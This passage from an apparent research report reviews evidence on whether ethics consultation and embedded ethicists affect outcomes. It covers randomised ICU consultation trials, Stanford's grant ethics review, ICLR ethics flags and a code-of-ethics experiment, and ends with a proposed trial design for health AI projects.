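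Staff also need a safe way to report problems. One of the panel's principles was that anyone at the company should be able to raise concerns without fear. DeepMind Health replied that staff could go to a manager, a clinical safety officer or a weekly risk meeting, or speak in confidence to the information governance manager. All of these routes were internal, which is a weakness if the concern is about the company's leaders. The law offers limited help. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but an alert that misses some patients on a ward would not count as one. A hospital should name someone outside the project to receive reports, and check a year later what has happened to the careers of the people who made them.

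### Signs an outsider can check

A board member, a journalist or a hospital thinking of buying a system can ask for evidence that is harder to produce than a statement of principles.

| Sign | What to ask for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Design changes | A dated list of changes, with the advice that led to each one | A list of workshops |
| Refusals | A project that the organisation stopped, delayed or narrowed, and its reasons | A statement that reviewers may recommend refusal |
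| Timing | The date the ethicist first saw the project, and the date the team chose its data and the outcome to predict | The date the ethicist was hired |
| Budget | The yearly sum, who controls it, and whether it can pay for outside experts | The number of ethics staff |
| Minutes | Rejected options, dissent, and written replies to advice | Attendance and approvals |
| Reporting | How many concerns staff raised, and what the organisation did about them | A policy that encourages staff to speak up |
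| Security | Who can close the ethics body, and whether they must explain why | A public commitment to ethics |

The chief nurse's record for the invented ward alert is an example of good minutes.

Some of these signs can mislead. A committee that has never refused a project may be a rubber stamp, or it may persuade people to improve or withdraw weak proposals before the vote. Asking for early drafts and withdrawn proposals will help tell the difference. A cancelled project doesn't prove that the ethics advice had influence, because the organisation may have had other reasons, as Stanford did for most of the tools that didn't go ahead there.

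Design changes are the most useful sign that ethics advice is being followed, but only if some of them hurt the organisation commercially. DeepMind had good commercial reasons to make Streams easier to use, regardless of what its reviewers said. It had much less to gain from limiting Alphabet's power over it, and it never explained how it would do so. An outsider should ask for an example of a change that delayed a release, lost a sale or made the product more expensive.

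A company may refuse to publish such records because they contain trade secrets. It can still show them in confidence to a hospital considering its product. The hospital should ask for them before it signs, when the company most wants its business, and the contract should require the company to update the list of changes every year.

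## What trials of ethics consultation in hospitals found

A list of design changes can show that an organisation listened to its ethicist, but not whether patients benefited. To test whether ethics consultations about individual patients help, researchers have offered them to a randomly chosen group and compared that group with patients who received usual care. The few such trials all took place in intensive care units (ICUs), and the two largest had conflicting results.

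### The two largest trials

The best-known trial, by Schneiderman and colleagues (2003), enrolled 551 patients in seven American hospitals. *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (Nanavaty, 2003) describes and criticises it. Nurses looked for adult patients whose treatment was causing disagreement or soon would. For example, staff might disagree about whether to continue aggressive treatment, or relatives about who should decide. The researchers randomly assigned 278 of these patients to be offered a consultation. If the treating doctor consented, an ethicist held the consultation and offered a follow-up meeting. The other 273 received usual care, although staff could still request a consultation for them.

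The main outcomes were days in hospital, in the ICU and on life-sustaining treatment, counted only for patients who died before leaving hospital. Schneiderman and colleagues called this treatment "nonbeneficial" and expected consultations to shorten it without causing more deaths.

In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues (2013) tried a more ambitious form of ethics consultation at one hospital in San Francisco. In the consultation group, a bioethicist joined the care of every patient who had spent five days in the ICU, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. The ethicist met the patient and family, asked about their values, looked for open or hidden disagreements and followed the patient until discharge.

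In the table, the consultation group comes first in each pair, and the figures for days are averages for patients who died.

| | Seven hospitals (2003) | San Francisco (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| What led to a consultation | A conflict that nurses had noticed or expected | Five days in the ICU |
| Patients in each group | 278 / 273 | 174 / 210 |
| Died in hospital | 63% / 58% | 32% / 25% |
| Days in hospital | 8.7 / 11.6 | 23 / 21 |
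| Days in the ICU | 6.4 / 7.9 | 11 / 11 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.5 / 8.2 | 14.6 / 13.7 |

The three reductions in the 2003 trial were statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was not. None of the differences in the San Francisco trial was significant, and costs were almost the same in both groups.

Schildmann and colleagues (2019) reviewed both trials in *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, written for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They suggest that the results may conflict because the consultations were triggered differently. In the 2003 trial the ethicist had a disagreement to work on, whereas many of the San Francisco patients may have had no ethical problem. An earlier trial by Schneiderman's group fits this explanation. It enrolled 70 patients whom nurses had selected because of conflicts over values, and among those who died,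 the consultation group spent nine fewer days in the ICU.

The San Francisco trial was also less likely to detect a difference, because only 108 of its patients died, compared with 329 in the 2003 trial. But the small sample doesn't seem to have hidden a benefit, since the consultation group spent slightly longer in hospital and on ventilators.

### Doubts about the positive result

Nanavaty worries that many patients in the 2003 trial did not get what the researchers assigned them. Only 211 of the 278 patients in the consultation group had a consultation, and 77 of the 273 in the other group had one anyway. This probably matters less than it seems, because mixing the groups usually makes a real effect look smaller.

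A more serious problem is that the researchers compared only patients who died. Random assignment makes the two whole groups similar, but not the patients who die in each. Suppose a consultation leads a family to stop treatment for someone who would otherwise have left hospital alive, though very ill. That patient now counts among the deaths, probably with a short stay, and lowers the average stay for the consultation group. The averages don't show how often this happened, if it did at all. Nanavaty also points out that a larger trial might have found the five-point difference in deaths to be significant.

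The reductions are less certain than they appear. Schildmann and colleagues calculated a range of plausible values for each, and the ranges for ICU days and ventilator days both included no difference. The length of intensive care stays varies so much between patients that the result can depend on the method of calculation.

### The Cochrane review and later research

Schildmann and colleagues searched for controlled studies published up to September 2018 and found only four that qualified, with a total of 1,165 patients. They concluded that they could not determine whether ethics consultation works, and rated the certainty of the evidence as "very low", the lowest of four grades, for every outcome they could assess. Only one of the four trials explained how it generated its random sequence, and two never reported some of the outcomes they measured.

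The fourth trial measured whether patients' families and staff agreed on the goal of care, which is closer to the purpose of a consultation. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, studied 62 patients whose doctor or nurse had asked for an ethicist, in three surgical ICUs at a hospital in Taiwan. Families and staff agreed in 28 of 33 cases in the consultation group and in 7 of 29 with usual care.

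The difference is very large, but the researchers defined agreement differently in the two groups. They counted agreement in the consultation group if people followed one of the options the ethicist had called acceptable, whereas in the usual care group staff and family had to agree on an option. The staff who reported whether there was agreement also knew which patients had seen an ethicist.

Chen and colleagues also found a median hospital stay of 25 days in the consultation group and 70 in the other. Measured from the start of the conflict, the medians were 7 and 21 days. Much of the difference seems to have arisen before the conflict began, when no ethicist could have affected it, although medians can't simply be subtracted from each other.

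When Schildmann and colleagues combined the four trials, deaths were 10% more common with a consultation, though the plausible range ran from 1% fewer to 23% more. They argue that even a definite increase would not be surprising, since many consultations are about whether to limit treatment, and some patients would rather die without intensive care. The trials didn't record what the patients had wanted, so researchers can't use them to judge whether those deaths were a harm.

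Other reviews have sounded more positive. *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 16 studies, in which people liked the consultations and agreed on a decision more often. Becker's Hospital Review reported this under the headline *Clinical ethics consultations significantly reduce ICU length of stay*. The headline probably overstates the evidence, since Schildmann and colleagues regard their own findings as consistent with Au's.

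*The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 trials of ways to involve patients and families in ICU decisions, such as family meetings and decision aids. Only the 2003 trial and the San Francisco trial tested ethicists. Across all the methods, patients who died had slightly shorter ICU stays, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the difference matters in practice. That result excludes the San Francisco trial, which found no difference. The quality of decisions and communication did not improve.

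A much larger study from Taiwan can't show whether consultation helps, because everyone in it had one. One hospital there has required an ethics consultation since 2013 whenever someone asks to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,150 patients up to 2020. Among those with neurological conditions, the average hospital stay fell from 30 days to 23, and the time between consultation and withdrawal of treatment fell from 5.0 days to 2.6. The consultations may have helped, or staff may have become quicker at a procedure they were doing more often.

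### What studies of group discussion measured

Researchers usually evaluate moral case deliberation by asking participants about it, and their main questionnaire is the Euro-MCD. *Outcomes of Moral Case Deliberation* reports that its developers drew on existing research, three rounds of comments from 13 ethicists and ethics researchers, and tests with 73 healthcare workers. Respondents say how important they consider various possible outcomes, and whether they have experienced them in the sessions and in their daily work.

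For *Field-Testing the Euro-MCD Instrument*, Swedish, Norwegian and Dutch staff completed the instrument, 443 of them after four sessions of moral case deliberation and 247 after eight. More than 69% rated every outcome it lists as quite or very important. These ratings are useful for deciding what to study, but they don't show whether staff achieved the outcomes, such as better teamwork.

*Moral competence, moral teamwork and moral action* introduces the revised version, which divides the outcomes into the three groups named in the paper's title. According to *Fostering moral reflectivity in community pharmacists through moral case deliberation*, the revised version has 15 items, covering effects on the individual, the team and the case. The items on moral action come closest to patient care, but the participants still rate them.

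Two randomised trials went further by including a comparison group, though they too relied on questionnaires. One examined the effect of moral case deliberation on burnout and planned to survey around 450 staff in six ICUs at two hospitals, according to its registry entry on MedPath. *Individual-Focused Interventions for Physician Burnout* reports that after 21 months, the deliberation had little effect on emotional exhaustion, and staff felt a slightly weaker sense of accomplishment. But they reported less moral distress, the frustration and guilt that people feel when something prevents them from giving the care they believe is right.

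The other trial tested a similar method and found no effect on moral distress. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, randomly assigned nine wards at a Swedish university hospital to hold an hour's ethics discussion each month for six months or to carry on as before. Only 58 people completed all three surveys, fewer than the 70 the researchers needed. Moral distress was already low at the start, about 70 out of a possible 432, which left little room for improvement.

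After six months, staff on the discussion wards rated their ethical climate higher, at 43.9 out of 60 compared with 36.8 on the other wards. The two groups had started about two points apart. However, the climate questionnaire is based on the same theory of open dialogue as the discussions, and a high score partly means that people talk about ethics at work, which staff could be expected to report after six months of ethics meetings.

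None of this shows whether patients received different care. Moral case deliberation may well be worth an hour a month to staff who find it helpful, but a hospital should not justify it by claiming a proven benefit to patients.

### The dispute over what to count

The trials counted days in the ICU partly because hospitals already record them. A shorter stay can be good if it spares a dying patient unwanted treatment. It can also be a side effect of settling an argument sooner. But if relatives gave in because they were tired, a shorter stay would suggest that something had gone wrong. Nanavaty recalls a dying young woman's mother asking the patient's husband, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

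The researchers applied the word "nonbeneficial" to treatment of patients who died, but doctors usually don't know days in advance which patients will die. Schildmann and colleagues add that some of the treatment was probably what the patients wanted.

Money makes the dispute harder to settle. Tim Lahey, who chaired the clinical ethics committee at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, told Relias Media that "Not everything that counts can be counted", but that administrators want figures before they pay for staff. He therefore advised ethicists to cite the existing evidence, including the shorter stays in the 2003 trial. His advice is understandable, but an ethics service that is funded because it shortens stays may find it harder to support a family that wants more time.

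Chen and colleagues discuss four alternatives that other researchers proposed: whether the decision was ethical, whether people were satisfied, what staff learned, and whether the conflict ended. They knew of no instrument for measuring whether a decision was ethical, which is the most important of the four. Satisfaction is easy to measure but misleading. A family may dislike a good decision because it wasn't the one they hoped for, and a doctor may like a consultation because the ethicist agreed with them.

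The trials suggest that satisfaction also depends on who is asked. In Schneiderman's two trials, 93% of staff and 86% of patients and relatives found the consultations helpful, but over a quarter of each found them stressful. In San Francisco, 75% of patients and relatives in the consultation group rated the care highly, compared with 84% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but Schildmann and colleagues suggest that a service run by the hospital may lean towards satisfying hospital staff.

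Agreement is a better measure, since helping people reach it is one of the aims of a consultation. But everyone in a meeting can agree on something the patient would not have wanted. Schildmann and colleagues suggest comparing the care that patients received at the end of life with wishes they had put in writing. This seems the best available measure because it checks the decision against something outside the meeting, but it would cover few people. In a study by Lin and colleagues, only 50 of the 1,150 patients had an advance directive, although another 254 had expressed their wishes in some other way.

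Consultations can also be judged by whether the advice changed anything. *Clinical ethics consultations* includes a study of cases about whether an adult was competent to refuse treatment, in which consultations changed the treatment in at least half. This measure is similar to counting design changes in AI development, and it has the same weakness, because a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one.

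### What carries over to AI

The trials apply most directly when a dispute about AI concerns a single patient. If a model predicts that a patient will not recover, and the family rejects a decision based partly on that prediction, the ethicist's task is much the same as in the 2003 trial. The evidence is therefore relevant, though as uncertain as it is for any other consultation in intensive care.

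Advice on a design is different because there may be no dispute to settle. A nurse can usually see that a family and a doctor disagree, and can call for help. Nobody on the care-management project appears to have been arguing about whether to predict cost, so an ethicist who waited for a conflict would never have heard about that choice. The Munich group's embedded ethics would have an ethicist present before anyone has noticed a problem. Andereck and colleagues tried roughly this in San Francisco, without measurable benefit. Their trial is a reason to doubt that an ethicist's presence is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that early involvement is useless in software development.

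The best measure of a good consultation, whether patients got the care they wanted, also has no simple equivalent in AI development. An ethicist at the bedside can ask a daughter what her father would have wanted, and researchers can later check whether he got it. A developer has to choose one alert threshold for thousands of patients who want different things and have mostly never been asked. Researchers could check whether the reasons for the choice still hold up, or whether patients from the groups it affects find those reasons acceptable, but neither check would show whether each patient's wishes were followed.

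The difficulty of choosing an outcome carries over to AI development. Days in the ICU were easy to count, and so are meetings, completed reviews and design changes. An organisation that rewards its ethicist for any of these may get more of them without getting better decisions. Developers' praise for an ethicist is also weak evidence. Staff in the 2003 trial praised the consultations too, but we can't tell from their praise whether patients benefited.

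The size of any effect in hospitals is no guide to its size in AI development. A consultation concerns one patient and a decision that people usually make within days, so Schneiderman's group could compare 551 patients as separate cases. A design decision may affect a million patients but count as one case, because they all receive the same software. Few organisations have enough AI projects to assign hundreds of them at random. Advice on a design decision could do far more good or harm than a single consultation, but either effect would be harder to detect.

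The invented ward alert illustrates how hard it can be to detect one decision's effect on deaths. Lowering the alert's threshold for patients who need an interpreter was expected to catch six more of them a year. If early treatment saved one in three, the decision would prevent two deaths a year, too few to distinguish from chance in one hospital's figures.

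## What is known about effects on AI development

Since one design decision's effect on patients is so hard to detect, researchers who study ethics work in technology have mostly looked for effects that appear sooner. There are four levels at which the work might make a difference:

- **Learning:** what people say they learned or now think about
- **Decisions:** what a team decided or promised to do
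- **Design changes:** what changed in the system, its data or the way people use it
- **Patient outcomes:** what happened to patients

An effect at one level may not lead to an effect at the next. A developer of the care-management algorithm could have learned at a workshop that cost is a poor measure of need, the team could have agreed to try another measure, and the company could have changed the model. The sickest patients would still have gained nothing if the programme had no free places.

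### Stanford's condition for funding

An institute at Stanford University that funds AI research releases grants only after applicants complete an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) designed and ran this review, and describe its first year in *ESR*. They wanted to cover risks to society because research ethics committees in the United States look at risks to study participants and often decline to review AI projects without participants.

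Applicants write a page or more about the harm their project could do and how they will design it to reduce that harm. At least two academics read each statement, one from a related field and one from a different one. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and some applicants have to reply to its comments before it will support their projects. In the first year it asked for replies on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported all 41.

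Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants. People from 23 of the 35 projects answered, and 58% of them said the review had influenced the design of their research. But of the 16 people interviewed, only four could name something concrete they had changed. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another had changed its approach to privacy and possible misuse. The biggest change was in a project on buildings and well-being, which moved privacy to the centre of its research, though the researcher said only that "we might flip our whole research approach".

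The four named changes are better evidence than the 58%, because someone could check them. But they are reports of decisions, and many projects had barely started at the time. Six other interviewees expected the review to influence their work later, and five saw no effect. One said the panel's advice concerned data the team had already collected.

Some of the promises were much stronger than others. A team building AI tutors promised to design them assuming a teacher would be in the room. A team building sensors to detect stress at work promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, which would do little to stop an employer from misusing the technology.

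The review better supports the claim that outsiders notice risks. On 26 of the 35 small grants, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. But this doesn't show that the outsider has to be an ethicist, since the panel's members came from nine departments, from computer science to history.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. Reviewers and applicants had raised bias in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures don't measure what they did about those concerns. One team, which was building a model to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, went further than it had to after realising that someone could use the model to find poisons. It consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance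 was inadequate, and asked the reviewers for more help. In response, the reviewers developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Researchers may not keep a promise they made to obtain a grant once they have the money. Nobody has published a check on whether Stanford's researchers kept theirs, but evidence from a similar situation is discouraging. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared in public elsewhere, and compared each new version with the original.

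| What changed in relation to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last group included removing information that could identify people, adding safety tests and obtaining consent. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One author told the researchers that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

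This is unusually good evidence about design changes, because the researchers compared documents instead of asking people what they had done. But it doesn't measure the effect of the flags, because authors revise papers for many reasons and the researchers didn't compare these papers with ones that reviewers hadn't flagged. The study would also have missed any project that its authors abandoned because of a flag, which might be the largest effect.

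The reviewers, who were not embedded ethicists either, saw the work when it was nearly finished and had no further contact with it after the decision. An ethicist who stays with a project can check six months later whether the team kept a promise. This is a reason to prefer continuing work, though nobody has tested whether such checks help.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

Mittelstadt's evidence that professional codes have little effect included a controlled experiment, which is rare in this field. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the code of the Association for Computing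 Machinery, and showed them a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Participants then said what they would do in 11 situations, many based on dilemmas that developers had posted online. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers of students or professionals in any of the situations.

In some situations the code had little room to improve people's choices. In one, participants had to choose between copying a company's data onto a personal hard drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Among students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code chose to stay at the office, as did 32 of the 34 who hadn't. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would probably have missed any difference smaller than 25 percentage points.

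The decisions were also imaginary, and people made them alone, with no manager waiting for an answer. McNamara and colleagues found evidence that handing developers a document has little effect, but they didn't test what happens when a trained person discusses a real decision with a team.

One unplanned result concerned the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cheated pollution tests. Nineteen students recognised that one situation resembled the scandal, and none of them was willing to write such software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. But teaching with real cases, such as the care-management algorithm, takes little effort and may work better than teaching principles.

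### Regular questions in the laboratory

Socio-technical integration research (STIR) is closer to what an embedded ethicist does. A social scientist or humanist joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks and regularly asks the researchers a set of questions about decisions they are making. The questions cover what the researchers are trying to do, what problems they have met, what they could do differently and whom the work might affect. The researchers decide whether to change anything.

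Erik Fisher, who led the project at Arizona State University, reported on 30 of these studies in 13 countries. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. In 93% of the studies, researchers came to see their work differently. In 83% they thought more about values, and in 66% they adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research.

The visitors were free to drop the set questions, and how often they used them seems to have mattered a great deal. Researchers changed their practice in all 11 studies where the visitor used the questions frequently. Fisher's percentages imply that they also did so in nine of another 11 studies, where the visitor used the questions occasionally. In the other eight studies, where the questions didn't guide the conversations, nobody recorded any change.

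The gap is large enough to take seriously, but visitors weren't randomly assigned to use the questions. Visitors may have used them more in laboratories that were already willing to change. The questions also gave visitors a way to write down decisions, so those who didn't use them may just have recorded less. Some of the changes had more to do with efficiency than with ethics. One laboratory, for instance, cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process.

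The method takes little time and keeps the conversation on a choice someone is about to make, so an embedded ethicist could adopt it without waiting for better evidence. On the care-management project, asking "What could you do differently?" on the day the team chose to predict cost would have been more useful than a lecture on justice.

### A course for government IT staff

Training developers is cheaper than giving each team an ethicist. In *Digital ethics by design* (2025), Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel evaluated a course they had taught at a Dutch government IT organisation. It used Design for Values, a method in which designers identify the values at stake in a system, turn them into specific requirements and deal with conflicts between them. The course had six four-hour sessions over three months. Participants practised on two invented AI systems, one for charging electric cars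 and one for telling citizens which benefits they can claim.

The course ran twice, and the researchers brought participants back a year after one run and several months after the other. They asked participants to respond to 13 statements by raising a green card, a red card or both. The paper lists 12 participants, and each statement received nine answers. The table gives five of the statements in shortened form.

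| Statement | Agree | Both | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know more about ethical issues in data applications | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| I can raise ethical issues with colleagues | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| I use parts of the course in my assignments | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| The course gave me practical tools for daily tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| I now consult my team or clients about ethical values more often | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Most of this evidence concerns what participants learned. They valued having a shared language for conflicts that people had sensed but not discussed. They used it mainly in early conversations with clients, and said they hadn't used the method to turn values into technical requirements, the step that would change a system. Some took action in their organisation, for example by adding the method to contract documents or setting up a working group on AI.

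The people who most needed the course probably didn't attend. Participants were mostly volunteers who already cared about the subject, and several said that the project owners and clients who make the decisions should have been there. Some had noticed more discussion of ethics at work but couldn't tell whether the course was responsible, because the whole Dutch government had become more alert after a scandal over algorithms that falsely accused families of benefit fraud. Participants also gave their answers in front of their teachers, which probably discouraged them from using red cards.

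### Embedded ethicists in health AI

No evaluation of an embedded ethicist in health AI published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured patient outcomes. *From Embedded Ethics to Explainable AI*, a preprint about a system for intensive care, describes itself as the first in-depth case study of embedded ethics in the development of medical AI. Its stated aims are to improve the system's ethical quality and help the professions work together. A single case can show how embedded ethics works in practice, but not what the same team would have built without it.

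The Munich projects provide some evidence of design changes, including the care robot's data recorder. But Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who work inside technical projects have long had trouble showing practical results, and mention "a certain silence" in the literature about clear effects.

The table places the main studies by the highest level at which they have evidence.

| What researchers studied | Highest level | Comparison group | Who reported the effect |
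|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch course in Design for Values | Learning, with a few decisions | None | Participants |
| Code of ethics experiment | Decisions, all imaginary | Yes, chosen at random | Participants |
| Stanford's review of grants | Decisions | None | Researchers who had been through it |
| STIR in laboratories | Design changes, to research practice | Studies that didn't use the set questions | The visiting scholars |
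| Ethics flags at ICLR | Design changes, to research methods | None | Outsiders who compared versions |
| Munich care robot | Design changes | None | The project's own team |

### Why effects are hard to show

Most of these researchers relied on what people told them. Someone who has spent hours on a review has a reason to think it was worthwhile, and may sincerely remember an influence that the project shows no sign of. In Stanford's survey and interviews, far more people agreed that the review had influenced their design than could say how, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. Evaluators should therefore ask what changed and when, and request a document that shows the change.

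Many also evaluated their own work. At Stanford, the same research centre coordinated both the review and its evaluation, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. Bernstein and colleagues reduced the problem by asking people outside the review panel and the funding programme to conduct the interviews. A small project could take a similar sensible precaution by exchanging evaluators with another university.

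The lack of a comparison group is more serious. Every AI project changes between the first proposal and release, with or without an ethicist. If a team with an ethicist adds a test for bias, it may have already planned the test, or a journal may have required it.

Good ethics advice may also prevent harms that nobody hears about. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), a paper about ethics approval in data visualisation, gives a small example. An ethics review required the researchers to show people graphic content in person instead of online. They couldn't say whether this had protected anyone, because they never ran the online version.

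A software team can sometimes test an ethicist's advice by running the version it didn't release. Suppose an ethicist persuades a team to predict illness instead of cost. The team can keep the old model, run both on the same past records, and count how many sick patients each would have selected. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison after the fact. In this way, a team can estimate the benefit without exposing anyone to the worse model. The method won't work for advice that changes how nurses use a tool, or for advice to abandon the project.

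### A study that could find out

Participants in an expert discussion of research and development strongly recommended trying out new institutions and evaluating them rigorously, according to a Rockefeller Foundation note. For embedded ethics, researchers could feasibly test whether an ethicist leads to more substantive design changes than a checklist alone. Patient outcomes would be more important, but measuring them would require a trial with many different systems, each with enough patients.

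A group of research funders could run the study together. After choosing which health AI projects to support, they would randomly assign half of the projects an ethicist for two days a month, before the teams had settled on their data or the outcome to predict. All the teams would complete a good checklist. Funders already have the authority to require this, as Stanford's arrangement shows.

The researchers would have to define a substantive design change in advance. One workable definition is a change that alters which patients benefit or what risks they bear, so a new paragraph about limitations wouldn't count. The main result would be the share of projects that made at least one such change within 18 months.

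Suppose that 30% of projects would make one without an ethicist, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 50%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of projects needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.50 and p is their average, 0.40. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives (1.358 + 0.570)² ÷ 0.04, or about 93 projects in each group and 186 altogether.

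Stanford's review would take almost six years to assess that many proposals at the rate it had reached by 2024, so several funders would have to take part. A smaller effect would make the study impractical for most of them, because detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 356 projects in each group. The 30% is also a guess, so a pilot should measure the real figure first.

The researchers might prefer to assign whole hospitals to one group or the other, because developers in the same building talk to each other and an ethicist's advice would spread to the other group. The study would then need more projects, because projects in one hospital tend to resemble each other and each adds less information. With ten projects per hospital and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises by 45%, to about 135 projects, or 14 hospitals, in each group.

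Even if the result were clear, any outsider who came twice a month and asked questions might have the same effect as an ethicist. Testing this would take another group of about 93 projects with, say, an experienced nurse or a health economist in the ethicist's place, and more projects if the difference between the two kinds of outsider were small.

### Rating the changes fairly

Two raters who don't know which projects had an ethicist should independently compare each project's original plan with its final version. Someone else would first remove names, meeting notes and other clues from the records. The raters would use categories like those of Nishi and colleagues: no visible change, a change mainly in wording, or a change in procedures, methods or both.

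Ethicists tend to write things down, so their projects could appear to change more just because they have better records. To prevent this, every team should save its plans and models on the same fixed dates, and the raters should work from those rather than the team's own list of changes.

A change can also make a system worse, so a separate panel of clinicians and patients, also unaware of which teams had an ethicist, should rate whether each change would probably help patients, harm them or make no difference. The researchers should also record delays and costs, and follow projects that stop early, because a dangerous product that a team abandoned on an ethicist's advice would be left out of a study that counts only finished systems.

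### Cheaper designs

A hospital system that can't hire all its ethicists at once could study their effects by introducing them in stages. For example, a system with 12 hospitals could place ethicists in three of them every six months, in an order drawn by lot. The hospitals still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and every hospital would eventually get an ethicist. The analysts would need to compare hospitals at the same date, because AI tools and the rules about them change quickly. They would also need a rule for projects that are half finished when the ethicist arrives. The study may need as many projects as an ordinary trial, but most of its cost is money the hospitals would have spent anyway.

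Blinded rating can also be done with old records. A hospital could take 40 past projects, half of which had ethics advice, and ask outsiders to rate what changed, which might take a few weeks. The result would be only suggestive, since teams that ask for advice are probably more willing to change. HEAL-AI would be a good place to try this because, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*, a US funder of research on patient outcomes supports it.

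Nobody has yet tested whether ethicists notice what other people miss. The cheapest experiment would take a day. Researchers could give teams of developers and clinicians the plan for an invented system with a hidden flaw, such as a model that predicts cost when the aim is to find the sickest patients. Half the teams, chosen at random, would include an ethicist. If 30% of teams found the flaw without an ethicist and 70% with one, about 24 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Finding the flaw wouldn't mean that a company would fix it, because developers on a real project face deadlines and managers that the exercise leaves out.
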